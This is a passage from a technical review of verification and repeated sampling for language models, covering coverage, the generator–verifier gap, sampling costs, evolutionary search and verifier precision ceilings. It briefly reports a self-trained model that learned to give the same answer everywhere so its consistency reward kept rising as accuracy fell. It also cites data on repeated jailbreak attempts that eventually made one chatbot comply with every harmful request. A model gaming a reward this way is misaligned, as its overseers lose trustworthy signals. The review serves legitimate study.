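For the pilot, this is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, as it should be. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure is unstable when the labelled sample is small, and biased when the new candidates differ from the labelled ones.

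### The best candidate and the chosen candidate

Coverage is how often a batch contains at least one correct candidate. A common mistake is to report it as the system's success rate, which is accurate only if the system always selects a correct candidate when there is one. If each program in the example has an independent 10% chance of being correct, coverage for a batch of ten is 65%. The team's system submits a program that passes the tests. At least one program passes in 86% of batches, and the submitted program is correct in half of those, so the system succeeds 43% of the time. With batches of 50, coverage is over 99% and the success rate is 50%.

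In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured this shortfall for models that select among their own answers. The test used 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, so grading was exact. Each model answered every problem eight times and then used its own judgement to pick one answer. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a correct one on only 36 (41.9%).

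Jain reports that this choice recovered 36% of the available improvement. If that improvement is the difference in accuracy between a single random answer and perfect selection, a random answer was correct about 35% of the time, the model's judgement raised accuracy by about 7 points, and perfect selection would have added another 13. The accuracy gap was positive despite the "cliff" because the gap measures the improvement from a random answer to the chosen one, while the "cliff" measures the remaining distance from the chosen answer to perfect selection.

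Jain tested two generators, and the shortfall was larger for the stronger one than for Gemini-3.5-flash. Jain concludes that the shortfall grows with capability, but two models are weak evidence for a trend. The evidence on outside verifiers is also weak. Verifying with a stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, and verifying with a weaker one reduced it by 2.3, but on 86 problems these are differences of three and two problems.

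### The first systematic measurement

Song and colleagues carried out the first systematic measurement of the accuracy gap in language models. Written out in full, their formula for it is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f),

where J is the average true score over all the questions. The other symbols specify how verifier g reweights the answers of generator f.

- x is a question from the task, and y is an answer to it.
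- u(x, y) is the true score of the answer, which is at most U_max. For questions with right and wrong answers, it is 1 or 0.
- û_g(x, y) is the score that verifier g gives the answer.
- w turns the verifier's score into a weight. The simplest version gives weight 1 to scores above a threshold and 0 to the rest.
- f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted generator. Its probability of giving an answer is f's probability multiplied by the weight, rescaled so that the probabilities for each question add up to one.

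A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point on this absolute measure, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. Let A(x) be the generator's average score on question x, and B(x) its average score after reweighting. Then

relative gap = the average over all questions of (B(x) − A(x)) / (U_max − A(x)).

The denominator is the room for improvement on that question. For the single problem in the worked pilot, the relative gap is 40/90, or 44%. The relative gap exaggerates small drops when accuracy is high. If reweighting lowers accuracy on one question from 99% to 98%, that question contributes −100%.

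For each question they drew 128 answers and checked each answer once, usually with the model that wrote it. They used models that had only been pretrained, since later training might make the results less clear. The models checked answers in several ways, such as rating the answer from 1 to 10 after some written reasoning, or labelling it "Correct" or "Incorrect". The table gives results for the Qwen-2 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. Each cell shows accuracy before selection, followed by the absolute gap in points.

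| Model size | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Natural Questions (trivia) | 4×4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2%, +0.6 | 6.5%, −0.1 | 0.7%, −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 48.8%, +2.8 | 13.9%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 |
| 7 | 76.4%, +2.0 | 29.1%, +0.8 | 2.1%, −0.1 |
| 72 | 81.7%, +2.1 | 41.5%, +0.3 | 8.8%, +17.0 |

The gap was modest for most models on school mathematics and essentially zero for all of them on trivia. Song and colleagues explain that recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it. More surprisingly, most models gained nothing from checking their own 4×4 Sudoku solutions, even though a short program can check a grid almost instantly. Only a few of the largest models improved, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 nearly tripling its accuracy.

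The absolute gap showed no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap grew with size, at least with the 1-to-10 ratings. On GSM8K it rose from 1.6% for the smallest Qwen-2 model to 14.3% for the largest. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. In the older Qwen-1.5 family, however, the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion one, so the pattern is looser than the conjecture suggests. Song and colleagues also state that the smallest models cannot improve themselves by checking their answers, but their own figures show the smallest Qwen-2 model gaining up to 4.6 points when it labelled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect".

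### What later work found about self-checking

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) extended the measurements to nine benchmarks and 37 models, including some further trained in reasoning. It measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of related models, and largest when it checked those of models from another family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more of the generator's mistakes it accepted. Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and 3-SAT than for questions that depend on knowledge, which agrees with the earlier results.

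Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, although Song and colleagues had found that the relative gap grew with scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. If they are right, a small gap can mean that verification already happened during generation.

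Pooling results from several problems can exaggerate the gap. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one, and the verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem and none to the hard one. Of the accepted answers, 90% are correct, compared with 50% of all answers. This looks like a gain of 40 points, but the verifier hasn't improved the choice of answer on either problem. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this by reweighting the answers to each question separately. Verifier gain is calculated over a whole benchmark, so it may include some of this effect. However, when Lu and colleagues checked it against actual resampling with 144 generator–verifier pairs, it predicted well which pairs would improve most.

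Several studies from 2026 also found little benefit from self-checking. Doguk Kim, in *SIEVE*, tested six small models and found that a simple self-check did not raise any model's accuracy on GSM8K. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 51 AIME problems that it had failed in all of 1,024 attempts. Under criteria fixed in advance, the model did not prove better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to generate better answers does not bring a matching improvement in checking them, although training it to check does improve its answers.

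*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) suggests the opposite. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each problem, filtered them with its own checks and trained on what remained. Its score rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, another competition. The checks probably carried some useful information, but a score after training is an indirect measure of the gap. Song and colleagues measured the gap before any training because they found that similar training improved models partly by teaching them to put answers in the required format.

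Skill at solving is also a poor guide to overall skill at checking. On 31 advanced mathematics problems, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared how well models wrote proofs with how well they judged 91 existing ones. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall judging, but 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs. GPT-5.5, one of the best at writing proofs, lost marks as a judge because it rejected many valid ones. A search can usually tolerate rejecting valid proofs better than accepting invalid ones, since it can draw another candidate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a judge accepts correct proofs and rejects wrong ones. Smaller open models came within about ten points of the leading ones but accepted substantially more flawed proofs. A single accuracy figure hides how often a judge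 accepts flawed proofs, which is what matters most when most of a search's candidates are wrong.

### Recalling facts and recognising them

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a gap for factual knowledge, which they distinguish from gaps in computation and aesthetic judgement. They trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a true statement before they could recall the fact unprompted, and the gap usually closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts made recall collapse, while recognition declined more slowly. When a fact changed, the models gave the new answer to a direct question but accepted both the old and the new answer as true.

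The same stages appeared in commercial models asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise obscure facts. They could recognise more of the better-covered facts than they could recall, and they could both recall and recognise the best-covered ones. GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the facts and judged 73% of statements correctly, averaged over the three subjects.

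The 28-point difference is the score on a judgment test minus the score on a recall test, so it is not an accuracy gap in Song and colleagues' sense. Guessing alone earns 50% on the judgment test. The smallest GPT-5.4 model recalled nothing and judged 39% of statements correctly, which counts as a 39-point gap even though guessing would have scored higher.

The measured gap also depends on which wrong statements the verifier is tested on. Davidson and colleagues made theirs by altering true ones, for example by shifting a basketball score by up to ten points. In a discovery system the verifier must reject the generator's own mistakes, and a model that has just produced a wrong answer may well accept it. This difference probably explains much of their disagreement with Song and colleagues, who saw no gap on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that Song's models had already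 learned the facts thoroughly, but the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the trivia questions correctly.

### When to measure again

The gap depends partly on the problem, since Sudoku has rules that make a grid easy to check and a trivia question usually has none. It also depends on the generator, the verifier, and how the verifier is asked to judge answers. On GSM8K, one 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points when Song and colleagues selected its answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", and gained 3.2 when it compared answers in a knockout tournament. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), changing only the prompt's wording raised a verifier's accuracy from about 81% to 89%, although with 60 questions some of that difference may be chance.

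A better generator can also make an unchanged verifier less useful. Song and colleagues found that the gap was larger with more capable verifiers and smaller with more capable generators, presumably because a strong generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

A verifier's error rates can change with the generator even when the verifier is a fixed set of tests. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) ran two models, Ornith and Gemma, on the same 72 tasks, and used one set of tests to accept answers and another to grade them. The first set accepted 25 of Ornith's 64 wrong answers (39%), but only 11 of Gemma's 67 (16%).

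This can mislead a team that reuses old error rates. Suppose the team in the worked pilot switches to a new generator and the tests now accept 26% of its programs. With the old rates, the correction formula gives a success rate of 20%, twice the old generator's. But if the new generator's mistakes are subtler and the false acceptance rate has risen to 20%, the formula gives less than 9%, so the new generator is slightly worse than the old one. The team can distinguish these cases only by labeling a sample of the new generator's programs.

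Training on the verifier's choices keeps changing the generator. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. The model answered each problem 32 times and received a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. At first, its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as when it was trained with the true answers. On the largest problem set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which made its answers agree perfectly. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so it could not reveal the failure. Shafayat and colleagues recommend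 deciding when to stop training by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, which would show the drop in accuracy.

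## How far repeated sampling gets with an error-free verifier

If a verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one, a search fails only if the money runs out before the generator produces a correct candidate. The amount needed depends on the generator's success rate and the cost of generating and checking each candidate.

### Coverage and the cost of a success

Suppose each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, so all n candidates are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is therefore

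1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. Drawing 1/p candidates gives a 63% chance of success, and drawing 3/p gives 95%. For p = 0.001, a 50% chance takes 693 candidates and a 99% chance takes 4,603.

A team that keeps drawing until it succeeds needs 1/p candidates on average. To see why, call the average E. The team always draws one candidate, and with probability 1 − p it is back where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. Each candidate costs one proposal and one check, so

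cost per verified success = (proposal cost + check cost) / p.

The table applies this to a generator with p = 0.001 that charges 10 cents per proposal.

| Cost of one check | Spent on proposals | Spent on checks | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a cent | $100 | $1 | $101 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,100 |

Cheaper proposals matter much only when checks are cheap. Halving the price of proposals saves $50 per success in both cases, which is about half the total cost with cheap checks and 0.005% of it with $1,000 checks. A generator that is right twice as often but costs $100 per proposal would raise the cost per success from $101 to about $50,000 with cheap checks, but lower it from $1 million to $550,000 with $1,000 checks. Expensive checks don't necessarily stop a search, but they make it worth paying much more for proposals that are more likely to be right.

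A verifier that never accepts an incorrect candidate but rejects some correct ones only slows the search. If it accepts 80% of correct candidates, 0.8p replaces p in both formulas and the expected number of samples rises by a quarter. The formulas are also nearly right for short searches with a good but fallible verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n times the false acceptance rate. With 100 candidates and a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, the success rate falls by at most one percentage point.

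### Early measurements

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five tasks. Two were sets of math problems with known answers, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The others were formal proofs that Lean could check, programming-contest problems from CodeContests, and real bugs in published software from SWE-bench Lite, where a fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. The models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, except on SWE-bench Lite, where they made 250.

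To estimate coverage for a smaller number of attempts k, Brown and colleagues did not need to run the experiment again. If C of N attempts at a problem were correct, the chance that k of them chosen at random include a correct one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

and coverage is the average of this over all the problems.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
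| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Pythia (eight sizes) | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

The SWE-bench Lite result attracted the most attention, because the best system at the time solved 43% of problems with a single attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

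Some of these verifiers made errors. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, although excluding those problems changed the results little. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. The MATH figure probably overstates Pythia-160M's ability, because only the final answer was graded and 10,000 attempts give the model many chances to guess it.

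Measuring coverage on GSM8K and MATH also requires already having the answer, which nobody has for an open problem. When Brown and colleagues had to choose an answer without it, most of the benefit of repeated sampling disappeared. On MATH, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of their best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

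Coding models now do far better than DeepSeek's did, though recent scores come from different sets of problems. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, listed GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 at about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, another subset of the same benchmark. Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder set, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, while those in SWE-bench Lite change a single file. The best models solved about 23% of the harder set in September 2025. Republic World's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Challenges GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on it by June 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a newer test, FrontierSWE v2, in November 2026.

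A better model and more attempts are partly interchangeable. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. The better model therefore needs fewer attempts, by a roughly constant factor, to reach the same coverage. No such factor exists for a model that never succeeds. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed on CodeContests because their training data contained less code.

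### Why coverage rises so slowly

If each independent sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all n samples fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Across a whole benchmark, however, Brown and colleagues often found a much slower, power-law decline. The negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly in proportion to n^(−b) for some constant b. Once most problems are solved, this quantity is close to the share still unsolved.

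Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed this to variation in difficulty between problems. If half the problems in a benchmark have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.000001, the average p is about 0.005, but putting that average into the coverage formula gives badly wrong predictions.

| Attempts per problem | Predicted from the average p | Actual coverage |
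|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 82% |

A thousand attempts solve nearly all the easier problems and one in a thousand of the harder ones. After that, the share of problems solved barely increases until the number of attempts approaches a million.

Real benchmarks have problems of many difficulties, so coverage climbs gradually instead of in two steps. Suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The unsolved share after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n over all the problems. For large n, only problems with very small p contribute, and for these (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). The unsolved share is then approximately

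∫ e^(−np) · C·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·n^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. This is a power law, even though the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially. A smaller b means a heavier tail of very hard problems. With b = 1/2, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, and with b = 1/4 it takes sixteen times as many.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a benchmark shows the power law only if its success rates have such a tail. They confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems using Brown's data for the Pythia models on MATH, and data on attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was an exception that supports the explanation. The attempts eventually succeeded with every request, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and the unsolved share fell faster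 than any power law.

The explanation also suggests forecasting coverage from an estimate of how p varies between problems, which should be more accurate than drawing a line through the coverage curve. On simulated data, this method predicted the exponent b with about a tenth of the usual error. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to predict coverage itself for many more attempts than anyone has made. Any such forecast relies on an assumption about the hardest problems, because it is hard to tell from 1,000 failed attempts whether a problem has p = 0.001 or p = 10^(−12).

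The curve for a single open problem is exponential, but the person trying to solve it doesn't know p. In the two-level example, a problem chosen at random needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If the first 1,000 fail, the problem is almost certainly one of the harder ones, and the expected number of further attempts rises to about a million. The money already spent is no reason to continue.

Someone with many problems can move the budget between them. If a problem already has k attempts planned, adding one more raises its chance of being solved by p(1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so a tenth attempt helps most on a problem with p = 0.1 and very little on one that is nearly hopeless or nearly certain to be solved. *Give Up to Get More* found that at least 13 published methods instead give the hardest problems the most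 attempts, which works when the budget is large enough to solve most of them. On the paper's hardest workload, allocating attempts using a related model's past success rates raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no method tested did better than giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn.

### Searches that build on earlier rounds

The analysis so far assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. Evolutionary search instead gives the generator some of its earlier candidates to improve, so p can change from round to round.

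Building on the best program so far can greatly reduce the number of proposals needed. Suppose a solution needs three separate changes to a starting program, and each has a one-in-100 chance of appearing in a proposal. A proposal made from scratch includes all three about once in a million attempts. If the evaluator gives a higher score for each change, a loop that keeps the best program so far can find them one at a time, in about 300 proposals. At 10 cents per proposal, the cost falls from $100,000 to $30.

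The gain depends on a score that rises at every step. If the verifier only accepts or rejects complete solutions, as in factoring, the loop has no partial progress to keep and does no better than independent sampling. If the second change lowers the score until the third is also present, a loop that always keeps the best program discards the second change and must find both together, which takes 10,000 proposals. Evolutionary systems therefore usually keep a varied collection of programs and sometimes develop one that is not currently the best, though this uses proposals that could have gone into improving the best one.

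*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared independent sampling with evolutionary search on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per problem. Each problem asks for a better bound on some quantity. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A very simple method, which showed the model programs chosen at random from those that had run successfully in earlier rounds, regardless of score, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts mean little, but its added complexity brought no obvious advantage.

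Changing the problem's formulation made a much larger difference. For one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and be easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Hints from experts also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with its usual detailed prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

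*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 30 search strategies on three mathematical problems with four open models, using more than 3.1 million proposals. Every strategy had the same number of proposals for a given model and problem. The baseline repeatedly asked the model for several modifications of the best program so far and kept the best one.

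No strategy was significantly better than this baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The strongest strategy picked a random earlier program instead of the best one 20% of the time. Its advantage looked significant on its own (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the number of strategies tested (p = 0.678). The full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, came last.

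This result shows that, in a loop that already improves its best candidate, more elaborate rules for choosing what to improve bring no reliable gain. It doesn't show that building on earlier rounds is useless, because the baseline does that too. It also doesn't show that all the strategies are equal, since each had only five runs per combination and some did much better than the baseline on particular problems. Gupta and colleagues exploited these differences by starting 12 runs with different strategies and dropping the weakest at three checkpoints. For the same budget, the average score rose from 84.35% to 85.75%.

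In all these strategies, a person fixes the rules in advance and the model only writes the next candidate. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the model direct the search as well. A coding agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments, and submits a candidate for scoring. When it stops making progress, it records what it has learned and a new session takes over. The new session can read the database but not the old session's reasoning.

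The clearest results come from a task that involved speeding up a program for a simulated processor. Every system used Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget. With $25, AgentDiscover cut the program to 1,016 processor cycles, fewer than any of the four rival systems managed with $118. With $100, it reached 960 cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best rival. On eleven mathematical and engineering tasks, AgentDiscover led on seven and tied on four. It also improved the best published bound in another of the AlphaEvolve problems, the first autocorrelation inequality, to 1.50274.

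Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the narrow wins may be luck, although the processor result is too large to dismiss easily. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from better search strategy, because AgentDiscover can run many experiments before submitting a candidate, and one of its candidates may therefore represent far more work than a rival's. On the eleven tasks, the only limit was 100 submitted candidates. The comparison at equal spending is fairer because it includes the cost of the model's preliminary work.

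On a scheduling task, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four agents sharing a database reached good solutions sooner than one agent, but they saw no clear difference at equal spending. With independent sampling, running attempts in parallel also shortens the wait, but the expected cost of a success is still (proposal cost + check cost)/p, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### What the generator never proposes

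*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives two limits that apply even when verification is exact. Its model is a loop that generates candidates, verifies them, stores those that pass and retrains the generator on the stored candidates.

The first limit is the generator's support, the set of candidates it has any chance of producing. Suppose retraining can change the probabilities of these candidates but never adds a new one. Then the loop can only discover candidates that were in the support at the start, because each round's support lies within the previous round's and the verifier only checks candidates the generator produces.

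Taken literally, this hardly restricts a language model, which gives almost every string of text some tiny probability. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore suggest considering the *effective support*, the candidates that the generator has a realistic chance of producing within the budget. If a particular proof is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces that exact proof about once in 6×10^45 attempts. Sampling has a realistic chance of solving the problem only if a great many proofs are acceptable or the model gives each correct token a much higher probability. A correct answer is therefore in the effective support when p is large compared with 1/n, which is the same condition as in the coverage formula.

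The assumption that the support never grows is also doubtful for many discovery systems. In the example with three changes, the probability of the full solution rises from one in a million to one in 100 after two successful rounds. Avestimehr and colleagues accept that the support can grow when a system combines or mutates earlier results, or when people guide it. The uncertainty inequality is a good example of human guidance, because the system could not propose functions outside the original class until Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem.

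Retraining can also make some correct solutions harder to find. If each round makes accepted candidates more likely, a correct solution that the generator has not yet produced becomes less likely. Avestimehr and colleagues show that its probability can fall so fast that the loop may never find it, even with unlimited time. Pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round prevents this, but does not enable it to produce solutions that had zero probability at the start.

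### The rising cost of further discoveries

The second limit applies to a search for many different solutions, such as a collection of new materials. As the search goes on, a growing share of its results are repeats of earlier ones.

Rank the correct solutions from the one the loop produces most often to the one it produces least often. Suppose that the frequency of the j-th is proportional to j^(−α), with α greater than 1. This is a Zipf tail, named after the linguist George Zipf, who found a similar pattern in the frequencies of words. After S correct proposals, including repeats, the j-th solution has appeared about S·j^(−α) times, up to a constant. That number is at least one for ranks up to about S^(1/α), so the number of distinct discoveries D grows as S^(1/α). Turning this round, S grows as D^α. If a steady share of all proposals is correct, then

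total generation cost ∝ D^α.

Making ten times as many discoveries takes about 32 times as much computing if α = 1.5 and 100 times as much if α = 2. If the available computing doubles every year and α = 2, the number of discoveries doubles only every two years. The law covers only the computing used to generate proposals, but if a team checks every proposal, the number of checks grows in the same proportion.

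The law rests on several assumptions:

- The frequencies of correct solutions follow a Zipf tail.
- The share of proposals that are correct, repeats included, does not shrink towards zero, and neither does the verifier's true acceptance rate.
- The search is still far from exhausting the field.
- Either the generator follows a schedule fixed in advance, or retraining keeps pulling it back towards a fixed starting distribution that has a Zipf tail of its own.

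The Zipf tail is the most questionable of these. Avestimehr and colleagues say that the cost law is not universal, and the theorem gives no value of α for any field. Without one, a researcher can conclude that new discoveries will take longer to find, but not how quickly the search time will grow. A loop can also reduce repetition by showing the generator earlier solutions or by moving to a new target after solving the old one. Either step could break the link between how often a solution appears and how long the search takes to reach the next one.

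The model also treats every discovery as one more item from a fixed list. This suits a catalogue of crystals better than mathematics, where one new theorem may make many others easy to prove. The law has little relevance for a researcher who needs only one solution to one problem, because the search ends at the first success, after an average of 1/p attempts, each consisting of one proposal and one check. For researchers who need many solutions, the growing rarity of new ones is harder to cope with if the verifier is fallible, because false acceptances can then outnumber new discoveries.

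## How verifier errors cap repeated sampling

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong candidates limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but the accepted candidate is no more likely to be correct.

### The success formula and the precision ceiling

Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, T the verifier's true acceptance rate and F its false acceptance rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability

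a = Tp,

and the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = Tp + F(1 − p).

Suppose a system draws n independent candidates and submits one of those the verifier accepts, chosen at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The verifier accepts at least one candidate with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. The submitted candidate is then correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepted. Multiplying the two gives the success formula, which Srinivasan Iyengar proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*:

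S_n = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and S_n approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. In the worked pilot, the tests accepted as many wrong programs as correct ones, so the ceiling was 50%. S_n was 43% for a batch of ten programs.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates (T = 95%) and 2% of incorrect ones (F = 2%), and one candidate in 100 is correct. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.0095, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = 0.0293. The success rate of repeated sampling therefore has a ceiling of a/s, or 32%.

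| Candidates | Coverage | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 31% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 32% |

With ten candidates, the verifier's errors hardly matter. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises coverage by 37 percentage points but the success rate by less than two. The formula also holds for a system that submits the first candidate the verifier accepts, so stopping there doesn't lower the success rate.

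The same verifier does much worse on harder problems.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Precision ceiling with F = 2% | False acceptance rate needed for a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 1 in 85 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 95,000 |

The last column sets a/s to 0.9, which gives F = Tp/(9(1 − p)). The tolerable false acceptance rate therefore shrinks in proportion to p. A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 50 is good enough for routine problems but nearly useless when the generator succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

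The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. If p/(1 − p) are the odds that a candidate is correct before the check, the odds after the verifier accepts it are

(T/F) × p/(1 − p).

Here T/F is 47.5, so acceptance improves the odds on the hardest problem in the table from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 210. Halving F would double the odds, while raising T to 100% would barely change them because T is already close to its maximum.

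The ceiling applies when no one checks the candidates the verifier accepts. If an expert checks each one and makes no mistakes, the verifier's errors raise the cost of a success but don't limit the chance of one. At the prices in the worked pilot (25 cents to write and test a program, $10 for an expert to read it), finding a correct program for the hardest problem would take about 10,500 programs and 211 expert readings, or roughly $4,700. Having the expert read every program would cost about $102,000.

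### Errors of software tests

The first systematic evidence for the ceiling came from programming. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of simple programming tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are later versions with many more. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to check whether accepted programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

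The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several weak models had precision ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling would have let them match it. These models are now far out of date, but for any pair of generators, more sampling cannot bring the weaker one level if its *accepted* attempts are correct less often than the stronger one's first attempt.

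Stroebl and colleagues also considered tasks on which a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in detail, even if computing cost nothing. On any single problem, a later accepted program is as likely to be correct as an earlier one. Across problems, though, programs accepted later are more likely to be wrong, because each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, just as each failed attempt is under an exact verifier.

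In their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. A single attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy problem but only 37% of the time on a hard one. A single rejection raises the probability that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after that first rejection.

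Iyengar instead measured the tests' errors as the share of wrong programs that the original HumanEval tests accept, and found that this share rose steeply with generator strength. Across 17 models, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The models ranked almost identically by this share and by accuracy (a correlation of 0.97), and ten models on MBPP showed the same pattern.

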